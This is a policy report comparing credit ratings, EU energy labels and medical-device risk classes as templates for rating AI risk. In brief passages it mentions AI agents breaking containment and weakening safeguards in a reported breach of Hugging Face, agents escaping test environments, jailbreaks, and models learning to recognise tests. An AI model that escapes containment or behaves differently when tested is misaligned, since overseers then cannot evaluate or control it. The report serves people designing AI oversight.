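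The supervisors also need judgement, especially for the safest grades. To measure a default rate of 0.1%, the middle of step 1, the regulation calls for a group of about 1,000 companies (1 ÷ 0.001), but Moody's never had more than 636 at Aa. For 2006 to 2011, the supervisors found 18 defaults among 5,150 Aa ratings, which pointed to step 2. Earlier and later periods pointed to step 1, and the supervisors chose that step partly because of how Moody's defines the grade. In the EBA's *Amended Mapping of Fitch Ratings’ credit assessments under the Standardised Approach* (2023), Fitch's BBB and B also stayed at steps 3 and 5 because of their definitions, even though their default rates didn't fit the expected level of risk.

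Newer agencies are also a problem because their records are short. EBA's *Mapping of Egan-Jones Ratings Company’s credit assessments under the Standardised Approach* had data only from 2008 to 2015, and over 90% of the agency's recorded defaults were related to bankruptcies. In case Egan-Jones had missed other kinds of default, the supervisors doubled the default count for the grades with the least data, but this did not change the steps. The supervisors had also wanted stricter treatment for any agency that still had too few ratings after three years, but the Commission refused because this would have protected the three largest agencies, which had about 90% of the market. The tables covered 26 agencies at first and 30 by 2018, according to EBA (2023).

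### Measuring risk without a record of disasters

No such record exists for severe AI harms. If 30 leading models were each used for a year and none caused a catastrophe, that would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as 9.5% per model per year (1 − 0.05^(1/30)). To show that the risk is below 0.1%, raters would need about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe, and developers would have replaced the models long before then.

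AI harms are also harder to count than defaults. Investigators may never learn whether a model helped an attacker, and one stolen model could cause many harms at once. Ratings also affect later outcomes. If a developer adds strong safeguards because it rated a model Critical, and no disaster follows, the rating may still have been correct. Credit raters face a milder version of this problem because a poor grade makes borrowing more expensive and default more likely, but they still see plenty of defaults at the lower grades.

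Raters could instead count smaller incidents, such as data leaks or agents that break out of a test environment. They would need a common definition of an incident, as the supervisors needed one for defaults, and they would have to correct for differences in detection. If two developers each had 100 serious agent failures a year, but one detected and published 80 of them and the other only 10, the more careful developer would look eight times as dangerous.

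Near misses are closer to the harms that matter most. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Weil (2026) points out that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents involved weakened safeguards and broken containment, as the gravest scenarios would. But nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe. If a developer has ten near misses a year and one in 100 would normally turn into a catastrophe, the annual risk is about 10%. If only one in 10,000 would, the risk is 0.1%.

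Another substitute is to test the rater's forecasts. A rater could publish probabilities for events that will soon be decided, such as whether anyone will find a universal jailbreak for a model within a month. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. For catastrophes the score is almost useless. If one rater forecasts a risk of 1% and another 0.01%, and nothing happens, their scores are 0.0001 and 0.00000001, which are both almost perfect even though the estimates differ a hundredfold.

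These substitutes could support a real mapping for common harms such as fraud. For catastrophes, AI raters would be worse off than the supervisors were with Aaa, because the supervisors could check the rest of Moody's scale against thousands of observations, which gave them some reason to trust its top grade.

### Issuers who pay and shop

Investors originally paid for credit ratings, which the agencies sold in manuals. In the early 1970s, the agencies began charging the issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds being rated. As the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies* explains, this gave an agency a reason to inflate a rating so that the issuer wouldn't switch to another agency.

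Ratings can become inflated even if every agency is honest. In a model by Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), an issuer collects several ratings and publishes the most favourable, and investors fail to allow for this selection. This ratings shopping benefits the issuer most when the product is complex, because the agencies' opinions then differ more.

Suppose two agencies score a simple bond, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The higher score will be 1.1 points too high on average. If the errors on a complex security have a standard deviation of 10 points, the higher score will average 5.6 points too high, and the highest of three will average 8.5 points too high. AI models are more like the complex security. FAR.AI and F5, for example, got very different results for GPT-5.5. A developer that could choose which test result to publish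 would gain a lot, even if every tester followed its own rules.

In the model of Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), a rating agency learns whether an investment is good or bad, and may lie about it because the issuer will pay only for a good rating. If the agency inflates the rating and the investment fails, investors find out and the agency loses future business.

For example, suppose the fee is $1 million and the agency's reputation is worth $20 million in future profits. In a boom, when a bad investment has only a 4% chance of failing, a false rating has an expected cost of $0.8 million, which is less than the fee. In a recession, when the chance is 10%, the expected cost rises to $2 million, so the agency does better by rating honestly. Booms also tend to bring in more investors who take ratings at face value, which increases the reward for inflating ratings. If AI ratings work the same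 way, they would be least reliable in the years when few failures come to light.

The best natural experiment on who pays for ratings comes from the 1970s. From 1971 until June 1974, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. Jiang and colleagues, cited in Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (2013), found that Moody's ratings were systematically higher in this period. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings essentially matched Moody's over the next three years. The comparison is unusually clean because S&P changed whom it charged while Moody's didn't. It shows that the source of payment affected how generous ratings were, though S&P could have been too strict before the change.

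### What happened when Fitch grew

Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested whether competition disciplines lax rating agencies by studying Fitch, which had a very small market share until it merged with another agency, IBCA, in 1997. After the merger and several acquisitions, Fitch rated about a quarter of the bonds in a typical industry by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare ratings across industries as that share changed.

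Ratings tended to be higher in the industries where Fitch had a larger share, and they became worse at predicting defaults. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh think the pattern suggests a broader decline in quality, as Moody's and S&P earned less from each industry and had less to protect. The higher ratings seem hard to explain just by Fitch flattering weak companies to win their business. Fitch was more likely to rate a bond when Moody's and S&P had given it relatively low ratings, but if nothing else had changed, this would have made ratings look lower in Fitch's strongest industries, since it would have been rating more of the weak companies there.

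The earlier example shows how this could happen. With a 6% chance of failure and a reputation worth $20 million, a false rating costs the agency an expected $1.2 million, more than the $1 million fee. If a new competitor halves the value of the reputation, the expected cost falls to $0.6 million, and the agency can expect to profit from a false rating.

Kashyap and Kovrijnykh reach a similar result without assuming that agencies lie. In their model, an agency has to work to learn about a project, and nobody else can see how hard it works. Competition lowers fees, and agencies work less when fees are lower. The model also predicts that ratings are less accurate when issuers order them than when investors do. But investors order ratings even when the information isn't worth its cost, so having them pay isn't always better overall.

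### Evidence for issuer-paid ratings

Later evidence makes the case against issuer-pays less clear. The investment writer Klement describes a 2023 study in which Qin and Zhou compared S&P, which issuers pay, with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter on average. Over both one and three years, it predicted defaults more reliably and gave fewer false alarms. Egan-Jones was sometimes better than Fitch at warning of defaults.

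These results show that an issuer-paid agency can be more accurate than an investor-paid one, but they don't isolate the effect of who pays. S&P is much larger and has a far longer record, and it might have been more accurate still if investors had paid. But in another comparison that Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cite, the small investor-paid agency Rapid Ratings reflected bad news sooner than Moody's did.

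Issuer-paid ratings may also have a benefit that accuracy tests miss. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) models a firm whose value depends partly on its owner's effort and partly on fixed qualities the owner can't change. Investors already expect a certain level of effort, so they want information about the fixed qualities in order to trade profitably. The owner wants the rating to reflect effort too, because the firm may have to refinance its debt before the effort shows up in its results. A rater paid by the firm therefore includes both effort and the fixed qualities in its rating.

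In Chaigneau and Sahuguet's version of the model for credit markets, investor-paid ratings give the owner no reason to make any effort, while issuer-paid ratings reward effort with cheaper borrowing. They offer this as one reason issuer-paid ratings have survived decades of criticism. The model doesn't measure how large the benefit is in real markets, or whether it outweighs rating inflation. For AI, the benefit could be considerable where safety work is hard to see from outside. A developer that had improved its internal monitoring would want to pay for an audit that showed the improvement, whereas customers might pay only for tests of the finished product.

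Competition also seems more likely to improve ratings when the competitor is paid by someone else. Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones began covering it. Egan-Jones could expose an inflated rating without competing for the issuer's fee. Fitch competed with S&P for those fees, which probably explains why its growth had the opposite effect. An AI rating that developers pay for would similarly benefit from checks by testers whom developers don't pay.

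A public AI rating can't easily copy Egan-Jones's subscription model, though. Investors subscribe because a rating gives them information that others lack, and they would have no reason to pay for one that is free to everyone. Developers, taxpayers, donors or insurers would have to fund it instead.

### Ratings with the force of law

Payment by issuers did more damage because the law required good ratings. In 1936 US regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative, and insurance and pension regulators later adopted similar rules. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) named Moody's, S&P and Fitch as the agencies whose ratings counted towards brokers' capital requirements, and other regulators followed. The SEC approved only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and mergers left only the original three.

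A high grade was now valuable whether or not it was accurate. According to the Mercatus Center, a bank had to hold capital of 4% against ordinary mortgages but only 1.6% against mortgage securities rated AA or better. On $100 million, the bank could hold $2.4 million less capital. It gained almost as much from a generous rating as the issuer did, so neither had much reason to complain. In 2008, whole classes of these securities fell from AAA to junk very quickly.

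Some economists, including Cole and Cooley (2014), blame this legal reliance more than the source of payment. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cite that paper and a study that found that Moody's ratings were most inflated just above the cutoff for regulated investors. The 1970s comparison suggests that payment also mattered. The two causes reinforce each other, because an issuer will pay more for a grade that the law requires.

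The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and to use other standards of creditworthiness. US bank regulators now expect a bank to judge for itself whether a bond's issuer has adequate capacity to pay, while the EU kept its six credit quality steps.

Reliance on the agencies proved hard to undo. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, note that the agencies' ratings had become part of so many rules and financial arrangements that regulators could not credibly threaten to withdraw an agency's approval. Removing ratings from the law also works only if users can replace them. A large bank can hire its own credit analysts, but a school that wants to buy a chatbot can't realistically test whether it would give users help with weapons.

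### Auditors that AI developers choose

Clark and Hadfield studied the credit agencies because they were proposing a similar role for private companies in AI. In their plan, governments set the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one and switch between them. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, while governments test their results and revoke the licences of those that fall short. Clark and Hadfield wanted regulation to attract money and technical talent that government agencies lack.

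Clark and Hadfield accepted that without strong oversight, private regulators might compete only by lowering their standards. Before 2008 the SEC had little power over the rating agencies, and a 2006 law barred it from regulating their methods. US aviation shows how weak such oversight can be. One government inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff who did certification work on the government's behalf, and reviewed the work of only nine of them in 2014. Clark and Hadfield found a more hopeful example in an international scheme for medical devices, where manufacturers choose and pay their auditors but governments audit the auditors, though they thought it was too early to judge the results.

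By 2026 several legislatures had taken up versions of the idea. Connecticut created a pilot that lets the state approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help AI companies in court. A California bill, SB 813, would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would also rely on licensed verifiers.

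Weil objects that a developer would normally choose and pay its verifier, so verifiers that want repeat business would have a reason to be lenient. He thinks revoking verifiers' licences wouldn't solve this, because the government would need enough expertise to second-guess them, and it was using verifiers because it lacked that expertise. A certificate that protects developers from lawsuits would make the problem worse, because developers would value it whether or not it was accurate, much like the AA rating that let banks hold less capital.

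Weil's alternative is to make AI developers buy liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer, or hire a testing firm to do so, and would lose money if it underestimated the risk. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Policies would last a year, with a new assessment after a major change, such as training a new frontier model or releasing a model's weights. Weil cites Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers backed it in 1894 because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment.

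Manufacturers now pay Underwriters Laboratories themselves, an apparent counterexample to Weil's argument. He replies that toaster buyers demand serious tests because they are also the people a toaster might burn. Much of the risk from advanced AI falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack. On this reasoning, developer-paid ratings would be more trustworthy for errors that hurt the user than for misuse that hurts other people.

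Insurers can set prices without a long record of losses. They covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before such records existed, and charged more where they were unsure. For AI, they could base premiums on safety tests, the scale of deployment and training compute, and charge more when a developer's systems were hard to evaluate, which would reward openness. Premiums would also express different developers' risks in dollars, as Anterola and colleagues tried to do, but an insurer that guessed too low would stand to lose money.

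The premium would still reflect little of the risk of catastrophe, as Weil acknowledges. Suppose a developer has a 2% annual chance of causing $1 billion in damage and a 0.01% chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected losses are $20 million and $100 million a year. An insurer that can pay at most $10 billion expects to lose the same $20 million on the first risk but only $1 million on the second. Its premium, before costs and profit, would be about $21 million, while the true expected loss is $120 million. If the developer halved its chance of causing the larger disaster, the premium would fall by only about 2%.

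Weil therefore proposes requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones, and having public authorities monitor the risks that premiums don't cover. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as US nuclear operators do. This would make more money available for each claim and give developers a reason to care about their rivals' safety. It still couldn't cover the worst cases. For comparison, he cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

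## Energy labels: a fixed test and a scale that has to be reset

A laboratory can measure how much electricity a fridge uses before anyone buys it, so energy labels can be checked without the years of default records that credit ratings need. The European Union has required the labels on household appliances since 1995. Since then it has faced two problems that AI ratings share. Products improved until most of them got top marks, and some did better in the test than at home.

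### From a measurement to a letter

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) sets the general rules for energy labels, and the European Commission adds a separate law for each type of product that fixes the measurement method, the efficiency index and the cut points. Every manufacturer has to use the same format, normally seven classes from a dark green A to a red G. Most labels also show the product's energy consumption.

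Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2016* (2019), a laboratory measures a fridge's daily electricity use in a room at 16°C and again at 32°C. If a freestanding 300-litre fridge without a freezer uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at 16°C and 0.32 kWh at 32°C, the average is 0.24 kWh a day, or 87.6 kWh a year.

The law sets a standard consumption for a fridge of that size. For this simple type, this is 75 kWh plus 0.12 kWh per litre, or 75 + 0.12 × 300 = 111 kWh. (Freezers, extra doors and built-in designs get further allowances.) The efficiency index is actual consumption as a percentage of the standard, so this fridge scores 87.6 ÷ 111 × 100 = 78.9.

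The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2016* gives the cut points, and the last column converts them for the 300-litre fridge.

| Class | Efficiency index | Annual use of the 300-litre fridge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41 or less | Up to 45.5 kWh |
| B | Over 41, up to 51 | Up to 56.6 kWh |
| C | Over 51, up to 64 | Up to 71.0 kWh |
| D | Over 64, up to 80 | Up to 88.8 kWh |
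| E | Over 80, up to 100 | Up to 111.0 kWh |
| F | Over 100, up to 125 | Up to 138.8 kWh |
| G | Over 125 | More than 138.8 kWh |

The fridge is narrowly a D. Each cut point is about 80% of the next higher one, so a fridge must use roughly 20% less electricity to move up a full class. The distance between classes therefore has a definite meaning, unlike the distance between High and Critical on OpenAI's scale.

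The letter measures efficiency for a given size rather than total consumption. A 100-litre fridge has a standard of 87 kWh, so one that used 80 kWh a year would score 92 and get an E. It would use less electricity than the larger fridge with the D. A buyer who wants a low bill has to look at the kWh figure as well as the letter.

Manufacturers mostly test and classify their own products. Before selling a new model, they must enter it in a database called EPREL, which held about two million models by mid-2026. Anyone can look up a model's label and product data there, but only the authorities can see the technical documentation, such as the measurements and calculations.

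National authorities then check some of the products. According to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026), a laboratory test typically costs €1,000 to €10,000 per model. In one joint project, 43% of 265 tested products missed their declared energy performance by more than the permitted tolerance. The authorities had picked products they expected to have problems, so the rate for the whole market is probably lower, but a precise legal test doesn't guarantee accurate labels.

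### How A+ became the worst grade on sale

Manufacturers responded to the original A to G label by making more efficient products, which crowded into the top classes. From 2004 the EU added classes above A for fridges and some other appliances, first A+ and A++ and eventually A+++. To keep the number of classes at seven, it dropped E, F and G in 2011. After 2014, stricter minimum standards barred manufacturers from selling new fridges rated below A+. A+ was then the least efficient class on sale, although the label showed it in green.

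Faure, Guetlein and Schleich (2021), in *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences*, tested how much rescaling the label affected people's choices. In 2018 they asked 1,099 people in Germany to imagine that their fridge had broken down and they had to replace it. Each person was shown six pairs of fridges and chose one from each pair. The fridges differed in size, price, warranty, customer rating and energy class. One group saw the three levels of efficiency labelled A+++, A++ and A+, a second group saw them labelled B, E and G, and a third group saw both labels together.

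| Label shown | Extra amount people would pay for the best class over the worst | Estimated share choosing the best class |
|---|---|---|
| A+++ to D | €331 | 37% |
| A to G | €564 | 53% |
| Both | €331 | 37% |

The new letters made the best fridges much more attractive, but only when people saw them alone. They had no significant effect on fridges in the middle energy class. People tend to overstate what they would pay in hypothetical choices like these, though this should affect the comparison between groups less. The experiment also changed more than the plus signs, because the new label put the best and worst fridges five classes apart instead of two and moved the worst from green to red.

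A label that persuades more people isn't necessarily more accurate. Suppose one 300-litre fridge has an index of 46 (a B) and another of the same size has an index of 130 (a G). The B-rated fridge uses about 93 kWh less a year. At €0.30 per kWh, it would save about €420 over 15 years, which is more than people would pay under the old label and less than they would pay under the new one.

*Revising the Brazilian Labeling Program for Refrigerators* (2021), by the appliance-efficiency nonprofit CLASP, also advises against adding classes at the top. EU consumers were less willing to pay extra for an A+++ over an A than for an A over a D. Thailand had a similar problem after it added three stars above level 5, its highest class. Although 94% of Thai consumers refused to buy anything below level 5, CLASP found that such additions can confuse buyers and weaken a label. An AI developer that added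 a "Critical+" above a crowded Critical level would risk the same result, because Critical would start to look ordinary.

### Leaving the top class empty

The 2017 regulation required the Commission to return existing labels to a plain A to G scale in stages, and it set rules for future resets. Shops began displaying the new labels for fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions on 1 March 2021. A product that had been A+++ could now be a B, C or D. Measurement and calculation methods had often changed too, so buyers couldn't reliably convert an old letter into a new one.

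When the Commission introduces or resets a label, it must set the classes so that it expects no product to be in class A at first and at least ten years to pass before most models get there. If it expects the technology to develop faster, class B must also start empty. If it expects further technical progress, the Commission must review the label once it estimates that 30% of units sold are in A, or that 50% are in A and B together. It then has 36 months to complete a study and present the results. If neither share is reached within eight years, it must investigate what is holding the market back.

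Washing machines have improved faster than forecast, and electronic displays more slowly. Within six years of the review, 90% of registered washing machine models were in class A, while 25% of displays were still in G, probably in part because buyers and manufacturers like large, sharp screens. Fridges, dishwashers and lamps have developed largely as planned. Class A almost certainly now exceeds the trigger of 30% of washing machines sold, but the database can't confirm this because manufacturers don't have to report sales.

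Resets are also slow. The labels revised in 2019 took four to five years from the start of the review to publication, and later revisions have tended to take longer. By June 2026 the Commission had revised only six of the 15 existing labels, although the original deadline for most of them was August 2023.

The law currently gives shops 14 working days to replace the labels on display. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would let them sell products with the old label for 12 months after a reset. The proposal would not change the triggers or the empty top class. EU governments prefer four months, with 12 months for discontinued products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens energy and tyre labelling rules, targets supply chain accountability* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

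A long overlap could be more confusing the next time the scale is reset, because both labels will run from A to G. A washing machine with an old A could stand next to an equally efficient one with a new C. The law does require the new label to look different, and Faure and colleagues tested two labels on one fridge rather than different labels on different fridges. Still, their result is a reason to keep the overlap short.

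### Products tuned to the test

In the diesel scandal, cars contained software that kept emissions within the limits during official tests but not on the road. The EU then funded the ANTICSS project to find out whether household appliances were tuned in similar ways. Oeko-Institut's *Closing all roads to circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling legislation* (2021) gives the results for 24 models in eight product categories. The team judged that one model clearly circumvented the test and five were borderline. Because the team was following up suspicious cases, these numbers don't show how common the practice is.

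The clear case was a dishwasher with a declared capacity of 16 place settings. The manufacturer had told test laboratories, but not customers, to remove a rack and split the cutlery basket in two. As delivered, the machine held only 12.

| | Official test | As delivered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place settings | 16 | 12 | −25% |
| Energy per setting | 47.2 Wh | 60.9 Wh | +29% |
| Water per setting | 0.68 litres | 0.91 litres | +34% |
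| Energy class | A+++ | A+++ | None |

The energy class was the same either way, but a household would need to run the machine a third more often to wash the same dishes (16 ÷ 12). One of the borderline models was a fridge with a clock display that switched off if the door stayed closed for 24 hours. Nobody opens the door in the official test, so the display was off, but in a home it would be on nearly every day.

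The official test can't expose this kind of tuning, since the product passes it. The ANTICSS team slightly adjusted one condition, such as the load or the room temperature, and looked for a change in the result that was larger than that adjustment could explain. The results pointed to suspicious models but couldn't prove that a manufacturer had broken the law, because the team had not yet shown that other laboratories could reliably repeat the modified tests.

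The 2017 regulation bans products that automatically alter their performance in test conditions to get a better result. The dishwasher falls outside a strict reading of that ban because laboratory staff made the changes by hand. The ANTICSS team recommended widening the definition, restricting special instructions for laboratories, and giving authorities a legal basis for modified tests. The Commission's 2026 proposal does not change the wording of the general ban.

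A test can also be unrealistic without any trickery. In 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the label for vacuum cleaners after a challenge by the manufacturer Dyson, which objected that the official test used an empty dust container. An empty container makes results easier to repeat, but vacuum cleaners in homes fill with dust. Under the 2017 regulation, tests should be both repeatable and as close as possible to real use, but these aims often conflict. The Commission was still preparing a new vacuum cleaner label in June 2026.

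### What AI raters could copy

A fixed test procedure would also work well for AI ratings. FAR.AI and F5 disagreed about GPT-5.5 partly because they tested different things under different rules. A shared procedure could specify the model's configuration and tools, the number of attempts, and how to count requests that a filter blocks. The results could go into a public database like EPREL, which cost only €9.5 million to set up and run from 2017 to 2024, though this was well above the original estimate.

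The test questions would have to change because developers can train a model on published questions, whereas publishing the room temperature for a fridge test does little harm. Raters could keep the procedure fixed and draw new questions for each round, with small variations like those in the ANTICSS tests to reveal tuning. A ban on designing products to detect tests would help less for AI models than for appliances, because a model can learn to recognise tests without being designed to.

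The EU's rules on updates would also be useful for AI ratings. If a manufacturer changes an appliance in a way that affects the label, the law treats it as a new model that needs its own entry. The manufacturer also needs the owner's consent for a software update that would worsen the labelled performance. AI developers often change a model's filters and instructions after release, so without similar rules a rating could soon be out of date.

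AI has no equivalent of the kilowatt-hour, which means the same thing for every fridge in every year. Resistance to jailbreaks and honesty on long tasks have no common unit, so a total score depends on the weights someone chooses. Energy labels largely avoid this problem by basing the letter grade on efficiency and showing other qualities, such as noise, separately.

AI products also change too quickly for the EU's timetable. OpenAI's models saturated the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber test in a single generation. Suppose models halved their rate of unsafe answers every six months, and a label spaced its classes as the fridge label does. A model at the F–G boundary would need a threefold improvement (125 ÷ 41) to reach class A, which would take less than ten months. Leaving class B empty as well as A would add only about two months to the life of the scale. The Commission's review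 study alone can take three years.

Wider classes would last longer. If each cut point were a tenth of the one before, models would take more than eight years to cross the scale at the same rate of progress. But two models could then have the same letter even if one failed five times as often as the other.

### Why a safe level doesn't move with the market

An energy grade is relative because the Commission resets the thresholds for each grade as products improve. A relative grade suits efficiency because buyers have to choose from the fridges on sale, any saving is worth having, and no particular level of electricity use makes a fridge dangerous.

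A relative grade can understate or overstate danger. Suppose experts agree that a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons should fail in no more than one in 10,000 attempts. If the best model on the market fails in one in 100, a relative scale gives it an A, although it fails 100 times as often as the limit allows. Years later, the best models might fail in one in 100,000 attempts and the worst in one in 20,000. The worst would then get a G, despite failing only half as often as the limit allows. MLCommons' relative AILuminate grades have the same weakness.

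Resetting a capability tier could be worse than resetting an energy label, which always becomes stricter because products have improved. AI models become more dangerous as they become more capable, so a developer that wanted its top tier to distinguish the newest models would have to raise the threshold for that tier. Astra could then drop from Critical to High while still being just as able to break into networks.

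The level that counts as safe can change over time, since it depends on how many people use a model and how well society is defended. But a model doesn't become safer just because its competitors are less safe.

Even for appliances, the EU supplements relative grades with separate ecodesign rules that set minimum requirements. A manufacturer can't sell a product that fails them, however it compares with its rivals. The Commission estimates that the two policies cut the average household's energy bills by about €317 in 2024. It attributes about 27% of the savings to the label and most of the rest to the minimum requirements.

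## Risk classes set by regulators: medical devices and the EU AI Act

A pacemaker is in class III, the highest US class of medical device, because its failure could kill the patient. This is a hazard class, so it applies to every pacemaker. A model that failed in one patient in 1,000 each year would be in the same class as one that failed in one in 100,000, and a badly made elastic bandage is still in class I, the lowest. The energy label on a fridge, by contrast, is a performance grade, which depends on how well that model did in a test.

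Regulators use a product's risk class to decide how much checking it needs before sale. A patient can infer from a pacemaker's high risk class that someone has examined it closely, but can't use the class to choose between two pacemakers.

### What each class requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted about 1,700 types of device into three classes. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* explains that the class depends on the level of control needed to give reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation has four classes, with rules that consider, for example, whether a device enters the body and how long it stays there. For most EU devices above class I, the manufacturer must hire a notified body, a testing organisation approved by a national authority.

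| Class | Example | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| US I | Elastic bandage | General controls, such as registration and reporting of injuries. Most types need no review before sale |
| US II | Powered wheelchair | General controls, plus special controls for that type of device, such as performance standards. Most types need FDA clearance |
| US III | Pacemaker | General controls, plus premarket approval based on scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness |
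| EU I | Manual wheelchair | The manufacturer declares that the device complies. A notified body checks only special features, such as sterility |
| EU IIa | Hearing aid | A notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews the documents for a sample of devices |
| EU IIb | Ventilator | The same, with a larger sample, and a review of every device for most implants |
| EU III | Pacemaker | A notified body reviews every device, and the manufacturer normally needs a clinical study |

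A high US class can also mean that a device is unfamiliar. A device that resembles nothing already on the market starts in class III, even if it is simple. The manufacturer can then ask for a lower class through the De Novo process, which the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes as a route for novel devices that general or special controls would make reasonably safe. US class III therefore contains both dangerous devices and some that the FDA has not yet learned how to control by other means.

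### A matrix for medical software

Software doesn't touch the patient, so rules about implants and needles are of little use in classifying it. It mostly does harm by giving someone wrong information. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, started from this in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The document's matrix combines how serious the patient's condition is with how much the software's information influences the decision.

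| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact on patients. A situation is critical if accurate and timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious harm. Software "drives" clinical management if it guides the next step, for instance by picking out patients who need urgent attention. It "informs" clinical management if it only adds to what the doctor knows.

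Moving one column to the right or one row down usually lowers the category by one. The matrix therefore treats a less serious illness and a less decisive role for the software as roughly interchangeable. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but everyone who uses the matrix applies the same judgement, and they can see where they disagree about a product.

### One stroke program under three schemes

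An emergency department might use a program that reads brain scans and alerts a specialist to possible strokes. The specialist then looks at the scan and makes the diagnosis. A second version of the program makes the diagnosis by itself.

| Scheme | Basis of the class | Program that alerts a specialist | Program that diagnoses by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Controls needed for reasonable assurance of safety | II of three | III if it is a new type, or II if special controls are enough |
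| IMDRF matrix | Condition and role of the information | III of four | IV of four |
| EU guidance | A table adapted from the matrix | IIb, third of four | III, the highest |
| EU law, read strictly | Worst effect of a decision based on the output | III, the highest | III, the highest |

The FDA created a class II category for alerting software of this kind in 2018. That year it also assigned class II to a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation, so software that works alone doesn't necessarily go in the highest US class.

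In the EU, the alerting program could be in class III or class IIb. Under the law's Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is in class III if the resulting decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, as a missed stroke could. The table in *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025), by MDCG, a committee of EU member states, puts the program in class IIb because it only drives the decision. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the rule means.

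The numerals add to the confusion because Class III is the highest class on the US and EU scales, but category III is the second highest in the IMDRF's matrix. A hospital that saw only "III" on a brochure couldn't tell whether the program had been through the FDA's strictest review or the manufacturer had looked up the category in the matrix.

### What regulators managed to share

*Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (Patel, 2014) gives the IMDRF's goals as a common understanding of the types of medical software and their risks, and a framework that regulators could build into their own classifications. The IMDRF did not aim for identical classes, and the legal news site JD Supra noted at the time that the framework changed no member's legal requirements. Many countries have since adopted or adapted it, according to a review by the industry association APACMed (2025) that covers Australia,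 Japan and Singapore.

Shared definitions let a manufacturer describe its product once. If regulators agree on what a "critical" situation is, the maker of the stroke program can use the same description in Japan and the United States, even if the two regulators then assign different classes. The newer guidance, IMDRF (2025), covers how to describe software, identify its hazards and estimate its risks before discussing how to choose a category.

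Regulators also rely on one another's reviews. Singapore offers shorter reviews for devices that certain foreign regulators have already approved, and Australia accepts some EU certificates as evidence. The international audit scheme that Clark and Hadfield found promising lets regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States rely on a single audit of a factory.

The regulators share the evidence and then apply their own cut points to it, so they don't need a conversion table between classes. Governments could do the same with AI. Two countries could accept the same laboratory's cyber test of a model, even if the result led one to require a licence and the other to require only a report.

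The EU and the United States still have different legal classes, require different evidence for the same device, and define "device" differently. A 2016 US law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a device, if the doctors can check the basis for its advice. The EU would regulate much of the same software as a medical device.

### The EU rule that raised software classes

Before Rule 11 of the EU's 2017 medical device regulation took effect in May 2021, manufacturers could put much of their medical software in class I and declare for themselves that it complied. Rule 11 puts software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, where a notified body must assess it. For a small software company, the step from I to IIa is therefore much larger than it looks on the scale.

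The consultancy Citemedical's *Using the IMDRF Classification to Apply Rule 11* objects that the rule classifies software by how bad an outcome could be, without accounting for how likely it is. Software that calculates cancer drug doses was previously in class I and would now probably be in class III, as would software that schedules medical procedures. Suppose one dosing program makes a fatal error once in 10,000 uses and another once in 10 million. A strict reading of Rule 11 puts both in class III, although the first is 1,000 times as dangerous.

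There is a reasonable case for basing the class only on severity. Before a product is on sale, the estimate of how often it will fail comes mostly from its manufacturer, which has an interest in a low number. Outsiders can agree much more easily on severity, for example that a wrong dose of a cancer drug can kill. The notified body can then examine the failure rate after the class is set. The rule works less well for scheduling software, because almost any delay in medical care could conceivably lead to a death.

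Two nearly identical programs can also have different classes in December 2026, because one may still be sold under the old rules. A manufacturer can sell some medical software from before May 2021 under those rules until the end of 2028, if it met certain deadlines and makes no significant changes to the software.

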